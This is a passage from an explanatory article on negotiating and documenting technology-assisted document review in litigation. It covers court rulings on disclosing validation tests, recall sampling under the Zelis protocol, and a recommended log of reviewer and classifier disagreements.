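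A judge writing a protocol can require a test before anyone knows whether the review will go wrong. Once a protocol exists, a party that wants more must explain why the agreed terms are not enough. The LinkedIn plaintiffs were asking for information their protocol did not entitle them to. But a week earlier, according to ACEDS, the parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* had voluntarily agreed to exchange similar test results and even their prompts.

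Timing also affects cost. Restarting a review to meet a higher recall target is expensive, while drawing 300 documents from an existing training set takes a few days. For this reason, Hixson gave the FTC the sample but not the higher target.

These factors do not fully reconcile the LinkedIn and FTC rulings, which judges in the same district signed two days apart. Beeler would not order disclosure without evidence of a deficiency, while Hixson ordered it because the existing evidence could not settle the dispute. The FTC did have a more specific objection, about how reviewers had coded training documents, and it asked for a small sample to test it. Uber also had a poor record in the case. The FTC complained that the company had produced only 72 documents by March (Atkins, 2026, *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*), and in June a judge said it had been in "nonstop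 violation" of a deadline for producing data (Atkins, 2026, *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*). Hixson's reported reasons do not mention this history, so it may not have influenced him.

A requesting party without test results can look for a deficiency in the production itself. Forrest's article for ACEDS suggests looking for date gaps in a custodian's email, missing reports that other documents mention, and documents that a third party produced but the opponent did not. In the pump case, the hospital would have much stronger evidence than a low total if it found that the manufacturer had produced an engineer's replies about battery failures but not the messages they answered.

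### What to negotiate before the review

Both sides have more to gain from agreeing terms before the review than from arguing about them afterwards.

| Subject | The requesting party should seek | The producing party should seek |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Disclosure of any software that decides what people read or what the party produces | Freedom to change tools after giving notice |
| Search terms | Hit counts and a sample of the excluded documents | A date after which reopening the terms requires evidence of a gap |
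| Validation | A blind sample of accepted, rejected and unread documents | Smaller samples for small collections |
| Recall | A figure below which the parties must discuss more searching | A statement that no figure alone proves a review adequate or inadequate |
| Sampled non-responsive documents | The right to check how the party coded them | Use for that purpose only, with privileged documents removed |
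| Disputes | A shared log and access to the judge | A deadline for challenging a coding |

Parties can easily overlook how a protocol defines TAR. In an antitrust case against the healthcare company Zelis and several insurers, the parties settled their TAR dispute in July 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyer filed the agreed protocol with the *Joint Progress Report* (Paul, 2026). Two days later, the magistrate judge noted the agreement in *Scheduling Order* (Boal, 2026). The protocol defines TAR as supervised machine learning based on reviewers' coding decisions. A language model that follows a prompt and has no training set arguably falls outside that definition, although Beeler treated such a tool as TAR in the LinkedIn case. A safer definition would cover any software that ranks, labels or excludes documents, whatever method it uses.

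In other respects the Zelis protocol is a useful model. It requires regular checks of documents that reviewers accepted but the software ranked low, and of documents that reviewers rejected but the software ranked high. A party that finds a coding error must feed the correction back into the classifier. In a final blind test, an expert codes a sample of 400 accepted, 400 rejected and 1,200 unread documents. A recall of 70% creates a presumption that the review is valid, but the parties must also consider what the missed documents contain. The producing party identifies the missed documents in the sample but does not have to say whether a reviewer rejected each one or nobody read it.

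That last term is a drawback for someone investigating reviewer errors. The requesting party sees the estimated totals for each group but cannot match individual documents to them, so it cannot tell whether the most important missed documents reached a reviewer. A requesting party that wants to know should ask for each document's group before signing.

Companies under government investigation may have less room to bargain. Holland & Knight, in an alert republished by Mondaq, notes that they lack some of the procedural protections of civil litigation and that prosecutors sometimes insist on AI review before any search terms are applied. It advises negotiating the method before using it, because repeating a review is much more expensive.

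### What to record

A party may not have to disclose its tests, but it still needs to be able to defend its certification under Rule 26(g). For each disagreement that someone reviews, the team should record:

- the document's identifier and why the team chose it, for example as part of a random sample or a list of conflicts;
- the reviewer's original coding, its date and the version of the coding protocol in force;
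- the classifier's score or label, with the model version and any prompt;
- the second reader's blind decision, and any later change made after seeing the classifier's reasons;
- the final decision, who made it and why;
- what happened to similar documents and to the classifier's training.

The entry for the pump company's email asking "is the charging thing back?" might show that a reviewer rejected it on 3 March although the classifier scored it 0.93. On 10 March a second lawyer, reading blind, marked it arguable. The partner in charge then decided that questions about a known battery fault count as complaints, and added the rule to version 4 of the protocol. The team recoded 62 similar messages and retrained the classifier on 12 March. If the hospital later finds the original rejection in a training sample, the manufacturer can show that it corrected the mistake before anyone objected.

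The team also needs to record how it drew each sample, every document in the sample, and the results of all its tests, including the ones it failed. If it keeps only the result of the final, successful test, it cannot show how many attempts came before.

A log shared with the other side should be separate from the team's own. The shared log needs only the document, each side's coding and the outcome. The internal log contains lawyers' reasons. These may be protected as work product, but the team should write them as if a judge might read them. It is also uncertain whether prompts are protected. ACEDS describes two cases in which courts protected litigants' own prompts and another in which an expert's prompts were open to discovery. None of the three involved prompts for document review, so parties who want to exchange those prompts, or keep them private, should say so in the protocol.
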